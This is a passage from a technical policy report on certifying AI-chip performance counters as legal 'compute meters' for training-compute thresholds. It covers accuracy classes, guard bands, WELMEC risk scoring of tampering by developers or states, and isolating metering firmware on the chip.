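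The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points of utilisation. TF32 is an Nvidia format that programs store in 32 bits. The GB200 is newer than the H100.

| Chip and format | Average error, raw | Average error, corrected | Within 2 points, raw | Within 2 points, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
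| H100, 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200, 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
| GB200, 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

The errors look smaller in percentage points than they would as a percentage of the reading, which is how a meter's error would be stated. An error of one point is 2% of the reading when a chip runs at 50% utilisation, and 4% at 25% utilisation.

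The researchers also compared the formula with the figures that training software reported for 608 real jobs on H100s, which used between 8 and 5,888 chips each. The average was 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the software, but the two figures for a given job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Their correlation was 0.53. It rose to 0.78 after the researchers removed 82 jobs in which they had found errors in the software's count, and the paper's summary gives this higher figure. Agreement was better for large jobs. In the groups with 768 or more chips, the average gap was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, or roughly 2% to 12% of the software's figure. For jobs on 16 chips, the gap was about half of the software's figure.

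A gap between the utilisation reported by software and that shown by the counters does not show which figure is wrong. In one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% and the counters showed 26%. The software had treated parts of the model as four times their actual width, and so overstated the number of operations about threefold. After the correction it reported 18%, and Pedersen and colleagues do not explain the remaining gap. In another job, the software reported 26% and the counters showed 34%, because the software had left out recomputed activations. Including them raised the software's figure to 33%.

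### Where the approximation breaks down

Padding raises the operation count moderately for large matrices and seriously for small ones. With dimensions of at least 4,096 that are multiples of 128, the chip executed 2% to 3% more operations than necessary on average, and at most about 9% more. With less convenient dimensions, the average was around 5% and the maximum 12%. Below 512, the excess could be more than 50%. Whether the excess is an error depends on the counting rules. If the measurand includes padding, the corrected columns in the table reflect the counter's accuracy more fairly than the raw ones.

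The number format is a worse problem for anyone who wants to measure total operations. Tensor pipe activity is a count of busy cycles, and a chip performs twice as many operations per busy cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. This does not affect Nvidia's use of the metric, since the peak speed also doubles and utilisation stays the same. A compute meter, however, would have to multiply utilisation by the peak speed for the format in use. A chip at 50% utilisation could be performing 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers or 9.9 × 10^14 with 8-bit ones. On the GB200, the peak for 4-bit numbers is eight times that for TF32. The program's declared format does not reliably identify the right peak, because Nvidia's matrix library may run TF32 work on the 16-bit circuits.

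Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run that mixed three formats, on 6,144 GB200 chips for 711 hours. The counters and the software agreed to within one percentage point on average. But to calculate the software's figure, the researchers needed the number of operations in each format, which came from the training program. A developer who wanted a low total could misstate those numbers.

The clock causes two smaller problems. The monitoring software samples the frequency at a single instant, and on an H100 under constant load those samples ranged from about 1,200 to 1,560 MHz. Over 50 minutes the fluctuations nearly cancelled out, leaving an error of at most 0.22 points with 95% confidence. A mistake in the maximum frequency matters more, because it affects every reading. The H100's matrix circuits run at up to 1,830 MHz in the common training formats, while the chip's general limit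 is 1,980 MHz. Using the general limit would understate every H100's utilisation by 7.6%. Nvidia has not published a separate limit for the GB200's matrix circuits, so the researchers used the general one, which reproduces the advertised peak speed.

The formula ignores work outside the matrix circuits. Pedersen and colleagues consider that work negligible, citing an earlier finding that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models.

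### What class the counters could meet

With large matrices, a known format and padding included in the measurand, the formula's average error on an H100 was tiny. But an accuracy class limits the error of every reading within the rated conditions, so the figure to compare with the MID is the largest error, not the average. In 16-bit and 8-bit tests on the H100, every corrected estimate was within two percentage points. At 50% utilisation, two points are 4% of the reading, slightly outside the 3.5% limit for a class A electricity meter. The largest errors may have been well below two points, but the published figures do not establish a tighter bound. If the format is unknown, the formula could not meet any class in the MID, since a reading might be off by a factor of two or more.

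The chips can count operations far more accurately than this. For nvJet, Nvidia's main family of matrix programs, the researchers calculated the number of operations from the block sizes, including padding, and compared it with the profiling tool's count. The two differed by fewer than 1,000 operations in every case they tested. Multiplying two matrices 4,096 wide takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, so the difference there is less than one part in 100 million. Other families, including those that handle TF32 on the GB200, do not show all their block sizes in advance, so an exact prediction would require inspecting the programs as they run. Profiling also slows programs down, and engineers use it for short, targeted runs. To build a compute meter of class C or better, a chip designer would probably have to make counters of this kind run permanently. Nothing in metering theory prevents this,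 but nobody has shown it working across a month of training.

The law currently requires much less accuracy, since the European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within 30%. The margin is a percentage of the reported estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider that used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, could therefore report as little as 8 × 10^24 and still be within the margin.

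An error limit of 30% is 15 times the limit for a class B electricity meter at room temperature, but it would still be hard for a chip counter to meet. Recomputing all activations adds about a third to the computation in training, and the Commission excludes recomputation. In Nvidia's job with the 26% and 34% figures, a flawless counter would have exceeded the Commission's quantity by about 31%. A regulator would gain more from settling the counting rules than from moving from class B to class C.

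### A reading near the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and an approved meter shows 9.6 × 10^24. If the permitted error is 5%, the true total could be anywhere from 9.14 × 10^24 (9.6 ÷ 1.05) to 10.11 × 10^24 (9.6 ÷ 0.95), so the model could be on either side of the threshold. If the permitted error is 0.5%, the true total is between 9.55 × 10^24 and 9.65 × 10^24, and the model is below the threshold. For this reading, any permitted error under 4% would be small enough to establish that.

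The relevant error limit is the one that applies in service. If lawmakers doubled a compute meter's limit after installation, as R 76 does for shop scales, a meter approved at 2.5% would count as a 5% meter here.

A more accurate class narrows the range of inconclusive readings. The last column of the table gives the width of that range as training time on 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

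| Permitted error | Undecided readings (10^24 FLOP) | Width in training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the estimate (European Commission) | 7.7 to 14.3 | 19 days |
| 5% | 9.5 to 10.5 | 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 to 10.2 | 28 hours |
| 0.5% | 9.95 to 10.05 | 7 hours |

If developers' totals were spread evenly on either side of the threshold, few would land in the 5% range, but undecided cases could be more common than that because developers can choose when to stop training. A company that wants to avoid the duties could stop when its meter shows 9.9 × 10^24.

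### Errors across 10,000 chips

A large training run is measured by thousands of meters, rather than a household's one, so independent random errors mostly cancel in the total. Suppose 10,000 chips do equal amounts of work and each meter has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The standard deviation of the total's error grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the total grows in proportion to the number, so the relative standard deviation of the total is 2% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.02%. On a total of 10^25 FLOP, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

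If every meter instead reads 2% low for the same reason, the errors do not cancel, and the total is also 2% low, by 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding chips does not reduce this percentage error. Even if a common cause accounts for only 1% of the variance in the individual errors, the total's error is about 0.2%, ten times the figure for independent errors.

Compute meters of one design would mostly share the same errors, because they would run the same firmware with the same multiplier and the same assumed maximum frequency. Errors vary more between mechanical gas meters, because each meter's moving parts are slightly different. An accuracy class for compute meters should therefore strictly limit the average error of the type and could allow more variation between chips.

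Legal metrology has a precedent for this in the scales that manufacturers use to check packaged goods. The European Union sets one limit on these scales' mean error and another on the standard deviation of their errors. For a package of 1 to 10 kilograms, the standard deviation may not exceed 0.08% of the load, multiplied by a factor that the manufacturer declares. A comparable rule for compute might allow a mean error of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2%. With 10,000 chips, the error in the total would then be little more than 0.5%.

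### Who should bear the doubt

Even with the best meter, some readings will be too close to the threshold to tell whether the true value exceeds it. The simplest rule is to ignore the permitted error and treat any reading above the threshold as over it. Each side then bears some risk of a wrong result, as in electricity billing. This is tolerable in billing because a 1% error changes the bill by 1%, and unbiased errors even out over many customers. With a threshold, however, an equally small error can decide whether a duty applies at all.

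The law can leave a margin on one side of the limit, which metrologists call a guard band. German police deduct 3 km/h from radar readings up to 100 km/h before considering a fine, giving the driver the benefit of the doubt. If a regulator took this approach with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a compute meter accurate to within 5%, it could act only on readings above 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer were denied the benefit of the doubt, its duties would begin at a reading of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because the true total might already have reached the threshold.

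Whether the developer or the authority should bear the doubt about a reading near the limit probably depends on the consequence of exceeding it. If the developer would have to notify the authorities or assess risks, the developer should bear the doubt, because an unnecessary notification means some extra paperwork, whereas a missed one leaves the regulator unaware of the model. If the consequence is a fine or a ban on further training, a wrong decision would harm the developer much more, so the authority should have to show that the true total exceeded the limit even after allowing for the meter's error.

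At low voltages, the electricity rules protect the household, which has no say in which meter the utility installs. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses its own chips and would know their accuracy class when it bought them. If a less accurate meter made the developer's duties start at 5% below the threshold instead of 0.5% below, the developer would have a reason to pay for a better one. The Commission's 30% margin creates the opposite incentive if a provider may rely on an estimate below the threshold, because a rough method that happens to give a low figure is more useful to the provider than an exact one.

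## Choosing how much protection and scrutiny a meter needs

An accuracy class limits a meter's errors, assuming nobody has interfered with the meter. Regulators use a separate grade to set how well the meter's software must resist interference and how closely an examiner must inspect it. Protection and examination both cost money, so the grade depends on how likely fraud is and how much harm it would do.

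### Normal and raised risk

OIML D 31 leaves the choice of risk level to the committee that drafts the Recommendation for each category of instrument. The committee can consider the value of the goods, the social consequences of an error, the fraudster's motive and the instrument's exposure to fraud, which is greater for an unattended self-service device. It can also consider how much protection the industry could realistically provide.

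The type of device matters too. A built-for-purpose device exists only to measure, and its user has no direct access to any operating system inside it. A universal device, such as a PC, becomes a measuring instrument only through its software, and other programs on it may interfere. It also matters whether anyone can repeat the measurement or check it later. A customer who doubts a shop scale can reweigh the potatoes, but nobody can remeasure last month's electricity.

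The OIML gives no formula for combining these factors. Its examples of acceptable designs use two levels, normal and raised. At the normal level, a meter may identify its software by a version number stored as text. At the raised level, it calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the program's code, which changes if someone alters the program. The raised level also calls for a deep analysis of the software for weaknesses.

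A compute meter used to enforce a threshold would belong at the raised level on almost every factor. An AI chip is a universal device, the developer has a motive to understate the total, and nobody would repeat a month-long training run to check the count. Inspectors might rerun short segments from saved snapshots of the model, but Ansari says this method still needs research and development.

### The six risk classes

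WELMEC grades instruments more finely, setting separate levels of low, middle or high for software protection, software examination, and the conformity of each unit's software to the approved type.

| Level | Protection | Examination | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No particular protection against deliberate changes | Ordinary type examination with functional tests | Software works as documented, but its code may differ from the type's |
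| Middle | Resists simple, common tools such as text editors | Examiner also studies the software's documentation and may make spot checks | Legally relevant code is identical to the type's |
| High | Resists sophisticated tools such as debuggers | In-depth examination, usually of the source code | All code is identical to the type's |

There are 27 combinations of these levels, but WELMEC considers at most six to be of practical interest. The second column below gives the highest risk score an attack on the instrument may have, where 5 is the worst.

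| Risk class | Maximum risk score | Protection | Examination | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | low | low | low |
| B | 4 | middle | middle | low |
| C | 3 | middle | middle | middle |
| D | 2 | high | middle | middle |
| E | 1 | high | high | middle |
| F | 1 | high | high | high |

An instrument is in class C unless the rules for its category specify otherwise. WELMEC does not expect to put any instrument in class A. In class F, all of the software is legally relevant, so the manufacturer can't change even a menu without departing from the approved type.

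WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026) assigns classes to particular instruments. Water, gas, electricity and heat meters and fuel dispensers are in class C. For automatic scales and taximeters, the class depends on whether the instrument is an "embedded system", meaning that its software serves only the measurement and can be reprogrammed only through an approved update procedure. Embedded automatic scales are in class B unless they add up a running total, and all other automatic scales are in class C. Embedded taximeters are in class C, and others, such as one that runs on a general-purpose computer, are in class D. Some of these assignments are provisional and date from a 2004 questionnaire. The guide's foreword includes ordinary shop scales, but its chapter on weighing refers readers to an older guide for them, which WELMEC has not yet updated.

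### From lists of requirements to protected assets

Until 2026, the software guide consisted largely of lists of requirements, with extensions for features such as data storage and transmission. The lists left gaps that could matter. The storage extension covered only the long-term storage of measurement data, and the transmission extension covered only measurement data and parameters, so neither covered stored software or logs.

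In the 2026 version, WELMEC reduces the matter to one principle, "All assets must be protected". It derives the assets from the MID's essential requirements: software, parameters, measurement data, the measurement result, evidence of an intervention, and inscriptions such as the CE mark. The manufacturer must preserve each asset's integrity (nobody has improperly changed it), authenticity (it comes from the right source) and availability (it is there when needed). Protection may prevent a change or make it detectable. It must cover every copy of an asset, so a reading needs protection in the sensor, on its way to the processor and on the display.

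The full requirement is "adequately protected", and most of the work is showing what is adequate. WELMEC lists 13 general attack routes, including the user interface, the boot process, replacing parts and intercepting data in transit. For each route that applies, the manufacturer can adopt a solution from WELMEC's catalogue or design its own and justify it with a risk assessment, which the notified body checks. In class D and above, the manufacturer must also look for attacks specific to its own design. In class E, the examiner also needs the source code.

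This approach suits a new kind of instrument, because WELMEC intends the principle to apply to any technology without rewording. It also leaves more to judgement than a list does, so two notified bodies may disagree about what is adequate. The new guides date from June 2026, so the 18 months in which examiners may still use the 2025 guide will end around December 2027.

### Turning effort into a score

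A manufacturer that designs its own protection has to estimate how hard that protection would be to defeat. WELMEC's *Software Examination by Means of Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the method, which borrows from an international standard for evaluating IT security. The manufacturer scores each attack in five categories, with more points for a harder attack.

| Category | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for under a day, 4 for under a month, 10 for under three months, 19 for over six months |
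| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient user, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if known to only a few of the manufacturer's employees |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke tools |

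The total determines a probability score: 5 for up to 9 points, 4 for 10 to 13, 3 for 14 to 19, 2 for 20 to 24, and 1 for 25 or more. The manufacturer multiplies the score by an impact of 1 if the attack affects many measurements, or ⅓ if the attacker must repeat it by hand for each one. The rounded result is the risk score. If it exceeds the maximum for the instrument's class, the manufacturer must improve the design.

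Two of WELMEC's examples show how the points work. Trying all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit password, at 10 seconds each, takes a little over a day and needs no skill. This attack gets one point, so if it affects many measurements, the password is good enough only for class A. The other attack looks for the secret 32-bit starting value of a checksum that protects stored readings. A programmer could try all 4.3 billion possibilities within a few hours, but would first have to collect several thousand readings. This attack gets 18 points, so the checksum is good enough for class C, which makes the standard for a household meter fairly modest.

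Some attacks have several steps or alternatives, which the manufacturer can draw as an attack probability tree. WELMEC illustrates this with a taximeter that receives pulses from a sensor at the car's wheel. A driver can inflate the fare by feeding extra pulses into the cable with a needle or by installing a different pulse generator. Both require access to the cable, so protecting it would make both harder. When the attacker can choose between routes, the attack gets the points of the easier one. When the attacker needs both steps, the attack gets the higher score in each category, except that points for expertise and equipment are added if the steps need both hardware and software skills or tools, up to 8 points for expertise and 9 for equipment.

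The manufacturer may also take the attacker's motivation into account. It gives up to three points each for a small benefit, a high chance of being suspected and a severe punishment. The sum, from 0 to 9, becomes the minimum score for both expertise and equipment. For example, a householder who tampers with an electricity meter might get 2 because the gain is small, 3 because the only person who benefits is an obvious suspect, and 0 because the fine is small. The sum is 5, so even an attack that needs no skill or special tools would start at 10 points, 5 for expertise and 5 for equipment. WELMEC concedes that these scores are subjective and says "there is no wrong motivation score", as long as the manufacturer documents its reasons.

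### What a compute meter would have to protect

All six kinds of asset have a counterpart in a compute meter.

| Asset | In a compute meter | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Firmware that reads the counter and calculates the total | Install a version that skips some instructions |
| Parameters | Number of operations per instruction in each format | Lower the multiplier for 8-bit work |
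| Measurement data | Raw counts, and counts exchanged between chips | Replay an old, lower count |
| Measurement result | Total with the chip's identity and session | Attach another chip's total |
| Evidence of an intervention | Event log | Delete the record of a firmware change |
| Inscriptions | Type, serial number and accuracy class | Give an unapproved chip an approved chip's identity |

Ansari divides the likely attackers into three tiers. One consists of commercial actors who want to avoid reporting duties or licence costs. They would mostly attack the system's logic, for example by changing firmware where the chip does not properly check its signature, or by rearranging their work to evade detection. Ansari considers existing techniques sufficient against them in principle. The H100, for example, already accepts only signed firmware. But its designers added such features to protect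 cloud customers from one another, and these features do not protect the chip from physical attack.

The second tier is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries. They could buy equipment that recovers secret keys by measuring a chip's power use, or that disrupts a counter with sudden changes in voltage. One proposed meter design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have enough room for defences against such attacks, and expects a single processor in a hardened enclosure to be easier to protect.

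States, the third tier, have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit individual circuits with a focused beam of ions. A state might also introduce a backdoor during design or manufacture. Ansari considers the backdoor the more serious threat because it would affect an entire production run, whereas a laboratory has to edit chips one at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer owns its chips and wants their meters to read low. It could write firmware that undercounts and get it past the signature check. Or it could fit each circuit board with a device that uses voltage pulses to disturb the counter. The points in the table are illustrative. The developer has unlimited access to its own chips, so opportunity adds no points.

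| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the signature check | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 23 |
| Write firmware that undercounts | 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Firmware route (both steps) | 10 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 27 |
| Voltage route | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 22 |

The voltage route is easier, so its total of 22 applies to the whole tree. That gives a probability score of 2. The device would affect every later reading, so the impact is 1 and the risk score is 2. The meter would pass in class D and fail in class E.

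Motivation would not change the result. The developer's benefit is high (0 points), suspicion would fall on a small group (2) and the punishment would be a large fine (1). Together these set a minimum of 3 for expertise and equipment, which both already exceed. Possession of the chips matters much more. If the attacker had to reach them in someone else's data centre, 10 points for difficult access would raise the voltage route to 32. The firmware route's 27 would then decide the score, and the meter would pass in class E.

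Small changes in the estimates can also change the result. If better detection of voltage pulses lengthened the attack from under two months to under three, its total would rise from 22 to 25 and the meter would again qualify for class E. Nobody can predict the length of an attack on a new chip that precisely, so an examiner should be wary of a total just above a boundary.

### Which class for which use

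If a cloud company charged customers by the operation, the meter would resemble an electricity meter, and class C would be a reasonable starting point. Customers could compare the bill with their own estimates and change suppliers if the two kept disagreeing. But an AI chip is built to run other people's programs, so it is not an embedded system. If the metering software shared a processor with those programs, the taximeter rule would suggest class D, while class C would fit a meter with its own processor.

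For domestic reporting, class D is the lowest sensible choice. Class C protects against people using text editors, but AI developers employ engineers who use debuggers and write low-level chip software. Class D would also make the manufacturer consider attacks specific to compute meters, such as feeding the meter a false clock frequency. If crossing the threshold triggered a licence requirement or a cap, class E would be better, because a single flaw in the shared firmware could lower every developer's total, and the cost of examining the source code would be spread over very many chips.

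A treaty between rival states would call for the highest class available, class F. An AI chip as a whole could not meet it, because the chip's code would have to match the approved type exactly, which would prevent the owner from loading a new training program. Only a separate metering processor could qualify. Ansari makes a similar division on different grounds, favouring adapted performance counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and an enclosed processor for international agreements.

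### An owner with a state's resources

WELMEC's method can account for an attacker who possesses the meter. In the password example, the attacker is the meter's user, so the attack scores no points for opportunity. A state's attack on chips in its own data centre would also score none.

The state's resources are a harder problem. The method gives an attack more points the more time, expertise, secret information and special equipment it needs, and treats a high score as a sign that the attack is unlikely. An attack that occupies experts in several fields for more than six months gets 27 points for time and expertise alone, so WELMEC would class it as "very unlikely" even if the attackers needed no secret information or special equipment. That is sensible for a dishonest trader, who would spend more on the attack than it could bring in, but a state trying to hide a large training run could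 easily afford such a team.

The motivation score cannot correct this either, because it can only add points. The highest benefit category starts at roughly enough money to live on, so a professional fraudster and a government both get zero points.

An examiner could adapt the method by giving no points for anything the state already has. Time, expertise, equipment and opportunity would all score zero, leaving only knowledge, which can contribute at most 11 points. That gives a risk score of 4 for an attack that affects many measurements, so no meter, however well designed, could pass in class C or above. The change would correct the method's underestimate of the state, but the method could then no longer distinguish a strong design from a weak one.

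The impact factor can also make a serious attack look acceptable. An attack on a single measurement has an impact of ⅓, so an attack that a layman could carry out in an afternoon gets a risk score of only 2 (5 × ⅓, rounded), which is acceptable in class D. This is reasonable in a shop, where one false weighing costs a customer very little. But if an examiner treated the total for a training run as one measurement, an equally easy attack would be acceptable even though it targeted the only reading that a treaty was meant to control.

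The number of chips would probably be a better defence against a state than the difficulty of altering one, but the method gives no points for it. If 10,000 chips were equally busy, a state would have to disable the individual counters on 500 of them to lower the total by 5%. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state could edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and argues that the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. The number of chips is a defence only if each chip has its own secret key. If all the chips shared one, a laboratory that extracted it from a single chip could forge readings for the rest.

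A treaty scheme would therefore need a different test, based on how many chips a state would have to alter and how likely inspectors would be to notice. It would also have to cover the hardware, because WELMEC's conformity levels compare a unit's code with the approved code, and a chip with a backdoor in its circuits could run that code and still report a false count.

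## Separating the metering software from everything else

Much of the software in a modern meter has nothing to do with measuring. A fuel dispenser may show advertisements, take card payments and report faults to a service company, and its manufacturer will want to update these functions far more often than the metering. If an examiner approved all the software as one unit, even a new menu would be a change to the approved type. Manufacturers therefore separate the legally relevant software, which they can change only under legal control, from the rest, which they can change freely as long as it cannot improperly affect the measurement. Under the OIML's guidance, an update to software that performs no legally relevant function does not require a new verification.

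*Single-Device Integration of Legal Metrology and Third-Party Software via Virtualization* (Zingirian, Profeti and Botti, 2025) describes a certified metering head for fuel that also runs other companies' software. One company used it to build a system for refuelling aircraft. That company's software monitors sensors on valves, hatches and handrails and runs safety checks before fuel flows, while the certified software counts pulses from the flow sensor and stores the results. The company can update its safety checks without having the metering software recertified. Traditionally, it would have needed a second device to run them.

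### Dividing the hardware

The OIML's guidance starts with components, the pieces of hardware that an examiner can evaluate separately. The manufacturer lists every component that performs a legally relevant function, and the approval body decides whether the list is complete. A household electricity meter with its own display may be the only component on its list. The utility can connect a reading device to the meter's optical port without bringing that device under legal control, because the meter keeps the results and anyone can check them there. In a shop, a digital sensor may weigh the goods while a PC calculates the price and a printer prints the receipt. The list includes all three but not the stock-control system on the same network.

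A legally relevant component must communicate with other devices through a protective interface, a module that filters all commands and data sent to the legally relevant software. In the electricity meter, this module accepts commands that select which result to send. It discards any other command and returns an error message. A switch inside the sealed housing can extend the list of accepted commands, for example to let a technician adjust the calibration factor.

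Each command must have an unambiguous, documented effect, and the instrument may not contain hidden functions. The examiner can then decide whether each command on the documented list is acceptable. This works only if the list is complete, since one forgotten factory command that resets the total would defeat the interface's protection.

### Dividing the software on one computer

The same rules apply to software modules that share a computer. In one of the OIML's examples, several digital sensors send their data to a PC. The manufacturer puts all the legally relevant procedures into a library, a file of code that other programs can call. An ordinary application can call the library to start a measurement, but the library receives the sensor data, calculates the result and displays it in its own window.

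A dishonest application could try to bypass the library, read the sensors directly and display a different number. To prevent this, the sensors encrypt their data, and only the library contains the key. The application can still fail to start a measurement, but it cannot use the sensor data to produce a false one.

The OIML accepts this design at the normal risk level. At the raised level, where a compute meter for enforcing a threshold would belong, its example runs the legally relevant software and the rest in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate the programs inside them. The protective interface is the only channel between the two machines. Their configuration is also legally relevant, because anyone who could change it could open another channel. The administrator password is on a label inside the sealed housing, so nobody can read it without breaking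 a seal.

Zingirian and colleagues put only the third-party software into a virtual machine. The certified software runs directly on the metering head's main operating system and takes over the display and keypad during a measurement. The virtual machine can use at most one of the two processor cores, and it can read stored results but not change them. The researchers say both kinds of software worked flawlessly in real use, but they give no timing measurements and describe no attempts to break out of the virtual machine. Two of the three researchers work for the companies that made the metering head and the refuelling system.

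Isolation does not help if other software uses up the processor's time, so legally relevant software must have priority. The OIML illustrates this with an electricity meter whose converter turns the analogue signal into numbers. Each time a number is ready, the converter makes the processor interrupt its current task and store the number. A delay would make the calculated energy wrong. Communications also trigger interrupts, but the metering interrupt has a higher priority, so heavy network traffic cannot delay it.

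Other software must not receive measurement data before the primary indication, the first official display of the result. In the PC example, the library shows the result in its own window and only then lets other programs read it. It also checks repeatedly that no other window covers its own. Legally relevant modules may show intermediate values during a measurement.

Each software module needs a unique identification so that an inspector can find out which software a meter is running. The meter shows this identification on command, at start-up or during operation, and the certificate lists it. Any modification requires a new identification. The OIML gives the example of a flow computer with a three-part version number: one part for the software that counts pulses, one for the conversion to a reference temperature and one for the menu language. If only the language part differs from the certificate,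 the inspector knows that the counting software has not changed.

If the manufacturer cannot separate the software, or has no need to, all of it is legally relevant. This is a small burden for a simple meter with a short program that never changes, but it would be a serious one for an AI chip.

### WELMEC's list of ways to interfere

According to WELMEC, the MID's only requirement for parts of an instrument that are not legally relevant is that software providing other functions must not inadmissibly influence the measuring function. In its 2026 software guide, WELMEC treats such influence as an attack and lists the forms it may take. Other software might change the access rules, switch off a protection without leaving evidence, or take so much processor time that it impairs the measurement. It might also use measurement data to imitate the official display, which helps explain why the OIML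 withholds the data until after the primary indication. WELMEC also includes the procedure for updating other software, because an unrestricted update could overwrite the metering module. The examiner uses the kind of tool that an instrument in that risk class is supposed to resist, and tries to alter, delete or replace protected items.

WELMEC notes that software that uses too many resources typically affects an asset's availability, not its correctness or authenticity. This distinction is less clear for a meter that keeps a running total, because if the metering software cannot read a counter in time, it misses operations and the total is too low. For example, a 32-bit register that counts clock cycles at 1,830 MHz returns to zero after about 2.3 seconds. A developer who could delay the metering software for longer than that could keep full passes through the register out of the total.

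WELMEC's *Acceptable Solutions* (2026) describes several ready-made ways to protect metering software from other software. One is a command interpreter that forwards only permitted commands and gives no direct access to memory. Another reverses the OIML's PC example by putting the other software into a library, which runs only when the metering software calls it. The manufacturer can also limit the running time of other tasks or run the metering software under its own user account. WELMEC grades these solutions for classes B to D. A manufacturer aiming for class E would have to justify its separation with its own risk assessment.

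Some of these defences depend on the operating system, which may itself be legally relevant. WELMEC says that the boot loader (which starts the system), the kernel (its central program), and mathematical and cryptographic libraries are legally relevant in most cases. The OIML expects a checksum to identify the system's legally relevant configuration, including installed packages, user accounts and file permissions.

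### From the counting circuit to the report

An AI chip such as the H100, also called an accelerator, works alongside a server's ordinary processor. A reading from one of the chip's performance counters passes through several layers of software before it reaches a report. The table shows which layers would be legally relevant with today's counters, and which would be if the chip signed its own count.

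| Layer | What it does | With today's counters | With a signed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting circuit | Counts events such as busy cycles | relevant | relevant |
| On-chip firmware | Sets up and reads the counters | relevant | only the metering firmware |
| Driver | Carries commands and readings between the chip and the server's operating system | relevant | not relevant |
| Management library | Turns readings into figures such as utilisation | relevant | not relevant |
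| Cluster software | Collects readings from all servers and assigns them to jobs | the parts that do this | only the program that checks signatures and adds up readings |

With today's counters, a change in any layer could change the reported total, so every layer is part of the measurement chain. The operating system's kernel would also be legally relevant, because the driver runs inside it. The training program might be too, because a count of busy cycles does not show the number format. If the meter got the format from the training program, a developer could not change that program without changing the meter.

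Metering firmware is hard to separate from the rest of the firmware on the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia accelerator contains 10 to 40 small processor cores. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Unless the hardware blocks this processor from accessing the counters, an examiner would have to treat all of its firmware as legally relevant, including code unrelated to metering.

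The driver is a large program that manages memory, starts programs and supports new chips, and very little of it concerns counters. Nvidia releases new versions for data centres several times a year, often with security fixes, and firmware for the GPU System Processor comes in the same package. An operator with 10,000 chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers to keep up to date. In class C or D, the legally relevant code on each server would have to be identical to the approved version. The operator might then have to choose between keeping an approved driver with a known security flaw and installing an unapproved fix.

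A manufacturer that made the metering code a separate module within the driver would struggle to show that the code was protected. In Linux, the usual operating system for AI servers, all kernel code shares the same memory, so a faulty or malicious module can overwrite another.

The OIML's virtual machines would also be difficult to use in a data centre because they depend on an administrator password that nobody can read without breaking a seal, but a data-centre operator needs administrator access every day. For universal devices that must conform closely to the type or store cryptographic keys, the OIML suggests considering a fixed operating system and configuration, or even ruling out off-the-shelf devices. A developer could hardly keep a training cluster's software fixed for years.

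### Moving the boundary onto the chip

The encrypted sensors in the OIML's PC example suggest a better place for the boundary. A chip designer could put the counting circuit in a small metering block with its own memory and secret key. The block would sign each reading, together with the chip's identity, the session and a serial number. The driver, management library and cluster software would only carry the signed readings. They could delay or delete a reading, but a gap in the serial numbers would reveal a deletion, and any change to a reading would invalidate its signature.

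The OIML already accepts something similar when an instrument's owner displays its results on a phone. The instrument signs each result and sends it to the phone, which shows it with a bar code containing the result and the signature. Anyone who doubts the displayed result can check the signature. In a data centre, the regulator or an auditor could run the program that checks the signatures and adds up the readings. That program would be legally relevant, but it would not have to run on the developer's servers.

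The block's protective interface could have just a few commands, to report the total, identify the chip and its metering software, and start a new session, but none to set the counter to a chosen value. The designer would also have to prevent the GPU System Processor from writing to the block. The chip's main memory would be a poor place to store the count, because Nvidia allows other devices, such as network cards, to access it directly. WELMEC lists direct memory access among the hardware interfaces that an attacker might use.

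The rule on primary indication would cause a practical problem, because engineers read performance counters while a program is running to find out why it is slow, and they couldn't do this if they had to wait for an official monthly total. The block could sign a reading every second and then release it, which would fit WELMEC's version of the rule, under which other software may use the data once all legally relevant operations on it have finished. Alternatively, the chip could have separate counters for tuning, which would also stop a profiling tool from reconfiguring the legal counter during a training run.

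The metering block would need its own software identification. If its firmware shared a version number with the driver package, the number would change with every driver release, and an inspector could not tell whether the metering code had changed. WELMEC considers it a weakness when identifiers do not distinguish legally relevant modules from others. As in the flow computer, one part of the number could identify the counting firmware and another the table of operations per instruction.

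### Three designs for an on-chip meter

Ansari compares three designs for metering on the chip, which differ greatly in how much an examiner would have to approve.

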